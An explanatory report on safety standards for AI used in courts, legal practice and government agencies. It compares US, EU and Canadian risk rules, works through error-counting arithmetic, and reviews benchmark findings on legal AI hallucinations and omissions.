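# Safety standards for AI in courts, legal services and government before deployment

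## What AI does in courts and government, and what a safety standard consists of

Courts, law firms and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to look up and summarise the law, to draft court papers and regulations, and to help make decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit or whose tax return to audit. A safety standard is a requirement that such a system must meet before anyone relies on it. An *AI lawyer* is an AI system that does legal work for a client, with or without a human lawyer in charge. A *government AI* is one that a court or public body uses in its official functions. Many of the newer systems run on large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors.

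### Four kinds of use

Legal work for clients includes research, advice and the drafting of court papers. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, cites a 2024 survey in Illinois in which 90% of legal aid professionals reported little or no use of AI. A year later, 74% reported using it. People without a lawyer also use these tools directly. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, detection software put AI-generated text at roughly 1% in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. (Detectors misfire, but a steady rate of misfires would not produce a rise like that.)

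Judges and their staff use AI as an assistant. In Los Angeles, six superior court judges and their research attorneys are testing an AI law clerk from the company Learned Hand that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They use it to do research, summarize motions (requests for a court ruling) and help draft tentative rulings, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. The pilot began in February 2026 and mostly covers civil cases, though the contract, worth roughly $314,000, also provides for tests in criminal, family and probate divisions.

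*Adjudication* means deciding an individual case, such as a lawsuit, a benefit claim or a visa application. In July 2026, for example, the US Department of Veterans Affairs awarded the software company Salesforce a contract worth up to $1.6 billion, and Salesforce says its AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) will automate benefits verification, according to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses the company's agents to process requests in its Office of Appeals and other offices. A Salesforce executive said the agents will not make final decisions.

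Finally, agencies use AI to write rules and to enforce them. The US Department of Transportation plans to have AI write regulations, and it has already used AI to draft an aviation rule it has not yet published, according to a staff member whom ProPublica cites. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents. For enforcement, the IRS has worked since 2017 on AI that classifies tax returns and selects issues in them, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026).

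### Informing, recommending and deciding

Within each kind of use, it matters a lot how directly the AI determines the outcome. The AI *informs* when it supplies material, such as a research memo, without proposing an outcome. It *recommends* when it proposes an outcome, for example by drafting a ruling that denies a motion. It *decides* when its output takes effect without a person having chosen it.

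Judges who have taken a position mostly refuse to let AI decide cases. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales accepts AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making" in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for AI, says AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning", as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* reports that the South African judge Ingrid Opperman distinguishes AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last instance". In Illinois, Judge Sarah Smith has published limits on her own use of AI that allow editing and summaries but no delegated decisions, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois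 Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*.

The line between informing and recommending is much harder to hold, because the same product can do either. In Riverside County, also in California, court attorneys use Learned Hand primarily for research memos and do not let it draft tentative rulings, whereas the Los Angeles judges do. A tool should therefore be classified by how it is used, not by how its vendor describes it. A recommendation can also become a decision. One Los Angeles judge told the news outlet CalMatters, in an article republished by LAist, that they worried courts would take the tool's first analysis as a reference point and "get stuck" to it. Researchers use the term *automation bias* for this tendency to accept a machine's output when it should be questioned. A promise that AI will make no "final" decision does not settle much, because if an agent fails to verify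 a benefit and no official looks again, the claimant has received a decision even if the agency does not call it one.

### How much of this is going on

Most public information about US federal use comes from an annual inventory compiled by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). High-impact is a federal category for AI that forms a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives a 2024 total of 2,133, which makes the rise about 69%. Government Executive reports a rise of 105% because it uses a lower 2024 count of 1,757.

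Part of the rise appears to come from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to changed reporting, including the addition of research uses it had not listed before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA in either year, the rise drops to about 51% (own arithmetic). Clearer instructions from OMB probably account for some of the remaining rise, as the think tank Brookings acknowledges in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), though its analysts also see a real expansion.

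The count omits a good deal of government AI. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not take part, and participating agencies leave out most basic research. Brookings notes that the inventories also omit AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies may report common commercial uses collectively. These include writing first drafts of documents and summarizing long reports, which make up a fair part of what a government lawyer might want from a chatbot. The count also overstates how much AI is in regular use, because about 9% of the listed uses had already ended and nearly 60% of those with a known status were pilots or had not started. Some entries give almost no detail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Justice Department describes the output of one FBI tool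 only as "text". Each listed "use" is a scenario, so the count does not show how many claims it affects, which could be a dozen or a million.

In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University asked 502 randomly selected federal judges about their use of AI. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% said they use at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). This includes 19.6% who use AI "rarely". About 42% use it at least monthly, and 5.4% use it daily. Legal research is the most common task (30%). AI is used to "inform decisions" by 4.5% of respondents (about five judges) and to "make decisions" by 1.8% (about two).

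The random sample is a strength, and Daniel Linna, who co-led the study, believes it is the first of its kind, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). But more than three quarters of the judges did not reply, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The margin of error is about nine percentage points, without accounting for any such bias.

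### The five parts of a standard

A requirement that people can apply has five parts. The table shows them for an imaginary tool that writes research memos for a judge. The figures are invented.

| Part | What it fixes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What has to be true of the system's work | Each cited case exists and supports the point it is cited for |
| Measure | How to turn the property into a number | Share of citations that fail either check |
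| Threshold | The level the system must reach before it may do this task | At most 1 failure in 1,000 citations |
| Evidence | Which tests count, on what material, and who runs them | A test on 500 motions the court has already decided, by people independent of the vendor |
| Judge | Who weighs the evidence and can say no | A named committee of the court |

"The system must be accurate" supplies the first part of a standard, but only vaguely. Two vendors could both promise 99% accuracy, with one counting correct citations and the other counting memos without errors. If a memo contains 20 citations and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only about 82% of memos are free of citation errors, so the first vendor's system would score about 82% by the second vendor's measure.

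Neither vendor's count would include a case that the memo should have mentioned but did not. Williams separates *errors of commission*, where the output contains something wrong, from *errors of omission*, where it leaves out something it should contain. A *fabrication*, meaning a case, quotation or fact that the system invented, is an error of commission. A reader can find a fabrication by looking it up, but has to redo the research to find a missing precedent. As Williams also points out, the right answer to a legal question can depend on the jurisdiction, existing doctrine and the client's goals, so whoever sets the measure must first decide whose answers count as correct.

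Thresholds also vary with the task. A lawyer might tolerate a rate of bad citations in an exploratory memo that would be unacceptable in a brief filed with a court. The New York courts have set one such limit without using a number, by declaring general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research. Their technology division also approves tools, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task. A busy clerk could easily take "approved" to mean both.

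Existing arrangements tend to name the properties a tool should have but give little detail on how to measure them or what results are good enough. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said, in the article that LAist republished, that the court expects of Learned Hand what it expects of law clerks, such as "accurate legal research" and "sound analysis". The court's executive officer said that it evaluates the tool every quarter, but did not specify how. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias but has not published results. The Riverside court's executive officer said there are no set criteria or thresholds for expansion, because the question for now is whether the tool helps staff at all. These are pilots, however, and one purpose of a pilot is to find out what is worth measuring.

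Federal reporting has a similar gap. OMB asks agencies whether they tested a high-impact system before deploying it, but doesn't prescribe a field for the score, so an agency could truthfully answer "yes" about a system that did badly on the tests. Agencies' answers are also often incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on risk. The Treasury's inspector general for tax examined five high-impact uses at the IRS and found that four had no records of data-quality testing, ExecutiveGov reported.

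### Counting the errors that get through

The harm from a system's mistakes depends on how often it errs, how serious each error is, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Williams takes these three factors from risk analysis and argues that legal AI lacks a body of evidence on all of them. Existing studies measure how often particular tools err at a single point in time, but not how serious the errors are or how likely someone is to catch them.

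The *catch rate* is the share of a system's errors that human reviewers find before they do harm. With it, the first and last of the quantities combine into a simple formula:

uncaught errors = cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions with an AI system that gets 2% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. The system makes 2,000 errors, reviewers catch 1,200, and 800 people are left with a wrong decision. Either halving the error rate or raising the catch rate to 80% would reduce that number to 400. But reviewers may relax as the system improves. If the error rate falls to 1% and they catch only 20% of errors, 800 people are still left with a wrong decision. If the agency instead made a million decisions at the 2% error rate, reviewers would have to catch 96% of errors to keep the number at 800.

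An average catch rate can hide a low rate for one type of error. If half of the 2,000 errors are commissions, of which reviewers catch 90%, and half are omissions, of which they catch 30%, reviewers still miss 800 in total, but 700 of those are omissions. The formula also counts a misspelt name and a wrongful eviction equally, so severity needs a separate count, and it ignores correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn. Whether 800 is good or bad depends on how it compares with the *human baseline*, the measured performance of people doing the same task under ordinary conditions.

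### Why law asks for more

An error by a court or agency can do more harm than a shop's bad shoe recommendation, because a court or agency can take a person's money or liberty by force, and that person cannot switch to another government. The Learned Hand contract, for example, allows the tool's use on motions to suppress evidence. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, said an error there could send someone to prison who should not be there, or let someone off.

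Courts and agencies also commonly have to give people reasons for their decisions. A correct denial of a benefit is still defective if nobody can reconstruct the reasons for it, and a test that scores only outcomes would miss that defect. Brookings observes that administrators can trace an ordinary database query step by step, whereas an AI system's grounds for suggesting a denial may be hard to explain or even reproduce.

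The right to challenge a decision is difficult to exercise when people do not know that AI was used. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when generative AI wrote an entire document, and both refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know of the tests. The Los Angeles court says it tests on motions it has already decided, although the contract permits live cases. Appeals also help reveal errors, but only for people who manage to bring them. According to Williams, low-income Americans do not get enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems. An agency that judged its AI by the number of successful appeals would probably undercount errors most among the claimants least able to appeal.

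## How current rules sort uses by risk and what they demand before deployment

Governments sort AI uses into risk categories and attach most of the duties to the upper ones. This determines whether a use needs a demanding standard at all, which has to be decided before anyone can choose a threshold for a particular system. Applying the same standard to every use would either waste a lot of effort on tools like spelling checkers or hurt people by testing tools for setting bail too lightly. The United States, the European Union and Canada draw the line in different places, so the same tool can face heavy duties in one jurisdiction and almost none in another.

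### High-impact AI in the United States

The rules for US federal agencies come from OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. It classifies AI as high-impact when the output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to housing, credit, employment or government services, and health and safety.

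OMB also lists fifteen categories that it presumes to be high-impact. Several involve legal decisions:

- determinations about sentencing, parole and bail
- risk assessments of foreign nationals, including in asylum matters
- eligibility for critical benefits and services, and the detection of fraud in them
- the adjudication of sanctions and trade restrictions
- federal hiring, promotion and dismissal
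- translation that directly informs an agency's decision

An agency that thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to its chief AI officer and publish a summary.

This presumption is weaker than it looks because it applies to a listed use only where the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision. The agency must first decide whether the AI plays that role, which is the hardest question. A footnote confirms that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category and still not be high-impact. The list is also shorter than the previous administration's, omitting some uses that concerned election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

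M-25-21 covers only the executive branch. That includes the immigration courts, which belong to the Justice Department, but not federal judges, law firms or the Los Angeles judges who are testing an AI clerk. It also excludes national security systems and software that follows only rules written by people, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from its risk practices.

### What an agency must do before and after deployment

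OMB sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, and two of them come before deployment. The agency must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce the risks. If it has no access to the model, code or data, it may query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. (The second option leaves the test in the hands of the company that wants the sale.)

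The agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

Most of the remaining practices apply while the system is in use. Agencies must monitor it for adverse effects, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. They must give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". They must also give users and the public a way to send feedback.

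This supplies two of the five parts of a standard, a demand for evidence and a person who weighs it, but no measure or threshold. An agency can support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so it can complete the assessment without producing a score. It must have a plan to stop using a system that does not perform at "an appropriate level", but it decides what that level is. OMB had a decent reason not to pick one number for every use, since the same memorandum covers medical devices and loan applications. However, it could have required each agency to write down its own number before testing.

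An agency can lawfully run high-impact AI without all seven practices if the use is a pilot or has a waiver. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. People who interact with the system should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency must apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum size or length for pilots, which matters because many listed federal uses are pilots.

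To waive a practice, the chief AI officer must find in writing that following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. Without a waiver, any high-impact use that did not follow the practices after April 3, 2026 had to stop. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot rely on it in court to force an agency to stop such a use.

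M-25-21 appears to remain in force without amendment, and the federal personnel office still treated it as the controlling text in August 2026. In December 2025 OMB issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which adds neutrality terms to agency contracts for language models and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

### The European and Canadian alternatives

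The EU AI Act of 2024 binds both the companies that supply AI (providers) and the organisations that use it (deployers). Annex III lists high-risk uses. They include AI that evaluates eligibility for essential public benefits, AI that helps authorities examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and several police uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence. They also include AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a specific case. A European court that used AI for research memos would therefore start out in the high-risk category, even if the AI never proposed a ruling. A law firm could use the same product for the same research without entering the category, because the entry covers courts and alternative dispute resolution but not work for clients.

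Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or do a preparatory task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which roughly means using their data to evaluate personal characteristics. The provider itself judges whether the system qualifies and must document that judgement before the system goes on the market.

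Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design for human oversight. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must reach an "appropriate" level. Unlike OMB, the EU requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum figure. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own conformity, without an outside body.

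None of these high-risk duties apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties for Annex III uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on August 2, 2028.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019, with later revisions. It covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker in an administrative decision, including software that follows fixed rules. A department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a percentage score. A score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, where effects are minor and easy to reverse. Level II extends to 50% and Level III to 75%. Higher scores fall in Level IV, which is for very high impacts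 that may be irreversible.

The duties rise with the level. At Levels I and II a system may decide without direct human involvement, whereas at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, which are given for safeguards, gets a 15% deduction from its impact score. This deduction would move a system with an impact score of 58% from Level III to Level II, so a person would no longer have to make the final decision. Some of the mitigation points reward consultation and documented procedures, so paperwork can help a department avoid the requirement for a human decision-maker even if no one has measured how often the system errs.

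| | US: OMB, M-25-21 | EU: AI Act | Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal executive agencies | Public and private providers and deployers | Federal departments |
| What triggers the main duties | Output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Use appears in Annex III and no exemption applies | System assists or replaces judgement; duties rise with level |
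| Who sorts the use | The agency | The provider, in the first instance | The department, by questionnaire |
| Main duties before use | Test, impact assessment, internal independent review, signed risk acceptance | Risk management, data controls, documentation, logs, oversight design, conformity assessment; public bodies also assess effects on fundamental rights | Published impact assessment, data checks, bias tests; expert peer review from Level II |
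| Numerical performance threshold | None | None, but the provider must declare accuracy figures | None; the percentages only set the level |
| Status in October 2026 | In force | High-risk duties start December 2027 | In force |

### One asylum tool under three sets of rules

A model might summarize a 200-page asylum file in four pages, with page references, for the official who will then grant or refuse asylum.

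In the United States, whether an AI summary of an asylum file counts as high-impact may depend on how the official uses it. "Risk assessments" about foreign nationals are presumed high-impact, but a plain summary may not be one. The general definition would then apply, and the closest official interpretation of it concerns job applicants. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) treats AI summaries of applications as generally not high-impact if the official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis. If officials in practice approve the output without that review, the use is high-impact. This guidance does not govern asylum. But if the immigration authorities reasoned the same way, the same tool would be high-impact in an office where officials read only the summary and not high-impact in an office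 where they read the file.

In the EU the tool is high-risk by default because it assists the examination of asylum applications. Its provider could argue that summarising falls under the exemption for preparatory tasks, and the Act's preamble does give file handling, search and text processing as examples. I don't expect that argument to succeed for every summariser, because choosing four pages out of 200 can determine which facts the official considers. If the model also flags contradictions in the applicant's story, it evaluates the applicant's credibility, which looks a lot like profiling, and profiling would rule out the exemption. The provider of a tool that only indexes the file would have a much stronger case.

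Canada's directive would cover the tool simply because it assists a decision-maker, but the level it would be assigned is less certain. A wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution, which fits the description of an irreversible harm. But the questionnaire score also depends on whether a system only assists, and the mitigation deduction could lower the score further.

All three can therefore require some care with this tool, but none limits how often the summary may omit a fact that would have supported the claim, such as an arrest mentioned once on page 140. Such omissions are probably the most important errors for a summariser to avoid.

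### What agencies had done by the deadline

Of the three sets of rules, only the US rules have a recent, public compliance deadline for high-impact systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the risk management practices for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that did not comply. Its updated inventory contained one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

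Several other agencies had not shown that they met every requirement. NASA's spokesperson said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished and monitoring protocols were still in development. The State Department had no information on an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not respond. FedScoop later reported that Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late.

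Some agencies instead removed AI uses from the high-impact category. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. The Energy Department reclassified two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, which exempted them from the required practices. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services also reclassified several systems, leaving two high-impact uses among nearly 450.

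A system's new label may be correct. Copilot is a general office assistant, and the laboratory may have been too cautious when it first labelled it. This is hard for outsiders to judge, because the inventories seldom describe in enough detail how staff use a tool.

Agencies have used few waivers so far. The Energy Department had one that excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. But the department also classed that tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

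The Small Business Administration (SBA) shows how an agency can misclassify a use when it has no process for identifying high-impact ones. In April it was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general found that it had never implemented a process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general disagreed with SBA managers about a pilot, missing from the inventory, that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. The managers said it was not high-impact "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent". The inspector general seems to have the better case under the text of M-25-21, which presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact, though the classification again depends on whether a flag is a principal basis for what happens next.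 The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

Full compliance with OMB's guidance would still leave some risks unaddressed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the guidance does not fully address the main privacy risks and challenges. For instance, an AI system may reveal personal information from the data behind it. According to MeriTalk, GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known risks and issue guidance on matters such as privacy metrics, consent and the separation of sensitive data. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, says the guidance falls short on eight of the ten challenges GAO examined.

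### Can a human signature take a system out of the category?

Critics of the US definition of "high-impact" AI argue that an agency can avoid the safeguards by having an official sign off on the AI's output. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies justified a "not high-impact" label by saying the output was not the principal basis for a decision, and called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thinks the phrase "principal basis" could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to answer.

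The phrase predates the current memorandum. Just Security quotes it from the earlier OMB guidance and argues that Homeland Security read that guidance narrowly too.

Under the rules as written, an official's signature alone does not stop an AI use from counting as high-impact. OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OPM is stricter than its critics sometimes suggest. It calls the test "functional, not formal", meaning that the official's independent judgement must have supplied the justification for the decision. If an official rejects an applicant and records the AI's reasons without checking them against the application, OPM would treat the use as high-impact.

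The agency can take a system out of the category by claiming that officials review the record and exercise independent judgement, before anyone has shown that they do. Testing the system together with its reviewers would be a good way to check this claim, but the exemption removes M-25-21's duty to test. OPM partly makes up for this by asking for sampling and quality checks when AI screens applicants, and its model form commits the agency to reconsider if an audit shows that the review does not work as documented. OPM does not specify how large the sample should be or what share of errors reviewers must find.

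Independent review can also use up the time the tool was bought to save. Suppose, for illustration, that an official needs two minutes a page to read the 200-page asylum file. Reading all of it takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the agency allows 90 minutes per file, the official can read at most 45 pages and must rely on the summary for the other 155. An agency that claims both a large saving of time and a full independent review of the file should have to explain where the saving comes from. It may have an answer, since page references make checking faster, but the arithmetic is easy to do before deployment.

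It is unknown how often agencies use this exception wrongly. The 2025 inventory contains 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not, FedScoop reported. If all 110 determinations were wrong, the number of high-impact uses would rise from 445 to 555, or from about 12% to 15% of the total (own arithmetic). That count would still omit uses that an agency never recognised as belonging to a presumed high-impact category, like the SBA's fraud pilot.

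One of the contested determinations concerns ELITE, a Palantir tool that produces leads for Homeland Security. According to FedScoop, the department justified it by saying that the outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions. That may describe the output fairly, but if officers act on an outdated address, they could end up at the wrong person's door. The definition doesn't make clear whether it covers a tool that only directs officials to a location.

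### The cost of a broad category

Officials who favour the narrow reading worry that useful tools will go unused. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said agencies were assuming by default that any AI in hiring was high-impact. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* gives the average time to hire as 87 days. Gabe Menchaca, a former OMB official now at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes personnel offices as "super risk-averse". In Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026), he says agencies often wait for OPM's permission even when they are already free to experiment. If using AI to draft a job announcement requires the same impact assessment as using it to reject applicants, many offices will presumably keep writing announcements by hand. They may also treat the assessments as a formality, which would weaken them for the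 uses where they matter.

I find this convincing for drafts and aggregate statistics, where the AI does not evaluate any individual, but less convincing for OPM's other examples. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that AI could summarise and recommend candidates, greatly affecting who gets the job, without triggering the minimum practices. OPM also reminds agencies that they may still use a tool labelled high-impact.

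Friedler's broader question would cover influential tools like these, but also a search box in a case management system, so it would need lighter duties for low-risk tools. Canada's graded levels are one way to set them. A modest change to the US category would be to presume that any tool that summarises, scores or recommends in an individual's case is high-impact. The agency could drop some of the duties once a test had shown that its officials reach their own conclusions and find the tool's errors. Announcement drafts and office statistics could go on a short published list of exempt uses that need no individual paperwork. The agency would pay for one test per tool and workflow, a small expense for a system that handles thousands of claims but possibly too much for one that handles a dozen.

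## Standards for AI that does a lawyer's work

An AI lawyer that works for private clients mostly falls outside these risk categories. Lawyers owe professional duties to clients and courts, chiefly competence, diligence, candour to the court, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties bind people, and nobody can discipline software for breaching them, but each one implies something about the software's output that a tester can check.

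### From duties to testable properties

| Duty | Property of the AI lawyer's work | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | Every cited authority exists | Look up each citation in court records |
| Candour | Quotations match the source | Compare the text word for word |
| Candour, competence | Holdings (what a court decided) are stated correctly | Lawyers read each cited passage and judge whether it supports the claim |
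| Competence, diligence | The controlling law is there | Share of known controlling authorities that the tool finds |
| Competence | The law fits the court and the date | Ask the same question for several states and years |
| Confidentiality, loyalty | One client's data never reaches another | Plant invented facts in one client's files and look for them in another's answers |
| Competence, candour to the client | Uncertainty is stated where it exists | Compare stated confidence with actual accuracy |
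| Competence | The tool refers the person to a human when out of its depth | Share of cases needing a lawyer in which it does so |

Checking that a citation exists takes little effort. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that the Free Law Project builds for this purpose. Checking whether a real case supports a claim usually requires a trained reader. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should score whether each important claim is supported by its cited authority for the right jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. The status of the source also matters. For example, an accurate quotation from a dissenting judge is poor support for a claim about what the court decided.

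A warning attached to every answer shouldn't count as stating uncertainty, because it doesn't show the user which answers to doubt. In a London insolvency case this year, a junior associate at the law firm Pinsent Masons submitted a false citation from an AI tool, then answered the judge's query with an AI-generated explanation that was also inaccurate. Joanna Goodman reports in the Law Gazette that the tool had repeatedly displayed reminders to check citations.

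Testers also need to count refusals, or a tool could avoid every error by declining every question. Suppose one tool answers 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, while another answers 60 of them, gets 3 wrong and declines the rest. Only 5% of the second tool's answers are wrong, compared with 15% of the first's, but it gives 57 correct answers instead of 85. Which tool is better depends on whether the user can get the other 40 questions answered elsewhere.

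People without lawyers often leave out the facts that matter or start from a false belief about the law. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), the most likely and most worrying result is that a model bases its answer on the false belief. Tests of legal tools for these users should therefore include questions with missing facts or false premises, and score whether the tool asks for the missing facts or corrects the premise.

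Existing standards give little guidance on referral. The Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, commissioned *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026), a review of 234 documents from 70 organisations. The reviewers found that guidance on identifying vulnerable users was the weakest area and guidance on referral was similarly underdeveloped. Most of the standards assume that a lawyer stands between the AI and the client.

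### A brief with only real cases

Suppose an AI lawyer drafts a brief for a trial court in Brooklyn. It cites five real appellate decisions, quotes them correctly and describes them fairly. But all five come from other parts of New York State, and the brief leaves out a decision from last year in which the appellate court that binds Brooklyn judges ruled the other way. The brief will probably lose, even though everything it says about the cases it cites is accurate.

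A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each citation would finish in under an hour and find nothing wrong. To find the missing decision, the reviewer would have to research the question again, which might take five hours, and still couldn't be sure that nothing else was missing. Williams therefore concludes that reviewing the output cannot, even in principle, discharge a duty to catch omissions. The example is realistic, since a New York judge cited by Williams calls the neglect of controlling appellate authority a major problem in AI-generated filings.

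The duty of candour doesn't help much when an AI tool misses a decision that hurts the client's case. Under the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules, a lawyer must disclose controlling authority that is directly adverse to the client if the opponent has not, but only if the lawyer knows of it. A lawyer who relied on the tool and never saw the decision has therefore not breached this duty, though the lawyer's competence is in question.

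In a lawsuit, the other side has a reason to look for the missing case, though an opponent without a lawyer may not find it. Alex Smith of the software company iManage told Goodman that courts tend to expose AI errors because the parties are adversaries, but an error in a contract stays hidden until something goes wrong.

Omissions are easier to measure before deployment than to catch in use, because a tester can choose questions that courts have already decided. The tester then counts how often the tool finds the authority that settled them. This test only works if the reference answers are complete.

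### What independent tests have found

In an early test in 2024, Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked several general-purpose chatbots about federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*.

Vendors of legal research products hoped to do better with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool searches a legal database and then writes an answer from the documents it finds. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several such products in a study published in 2025. They registered their design in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient measure afterwards. The products gave answers that were wrong or that the cited source did not support on 17% to 33% of queries. Vendors had marketed some of the products as free of hallucinations, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

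UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites this range as evidence that retrieval does not stop hallucination. The range supports that general point, but it is a poor estimate of how a product performs today, because the study tested a few products on one set of questions and vendors keep changing their products.

Commercial products also did badly in a newer test of a different task. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane and Ouyang, 2026) used LaborBench, a set of questions about state unemployment insurance law. The reference answers come from a survey that US Department of Labor attorneys compiled by hand over several months. On yes-or-no questions, Westlaw AI scored 58% and Lexis+ AI 64%. Guessing would score 50% if "yes" and "no" were equally common. An ordinary retrieval system had scored 70% in earlier work, and a specialised tool called STARA scored 83%. STARA comes from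 Stanford, where the researchers work, so the test is less independent for STARA than for the commercial products.

The researchers then found that many of STARA's apparent errors were omissions by the government's attorneys. With these corrected, STARA's accuracy was 92%. The 58% and 64% rest on the uncorrected answers, so they can't fairly be compared with this figure. If the correction covers the same questions, the attorneys were wrong on at least 9% of them, so their accuracy was at most about 91% (this report's calculation). That is a useful baseline for lawyers doing exhaustive surveys of statutes in many states, but it is probably a poor guide to how well they find the controlling case in a single dispute.

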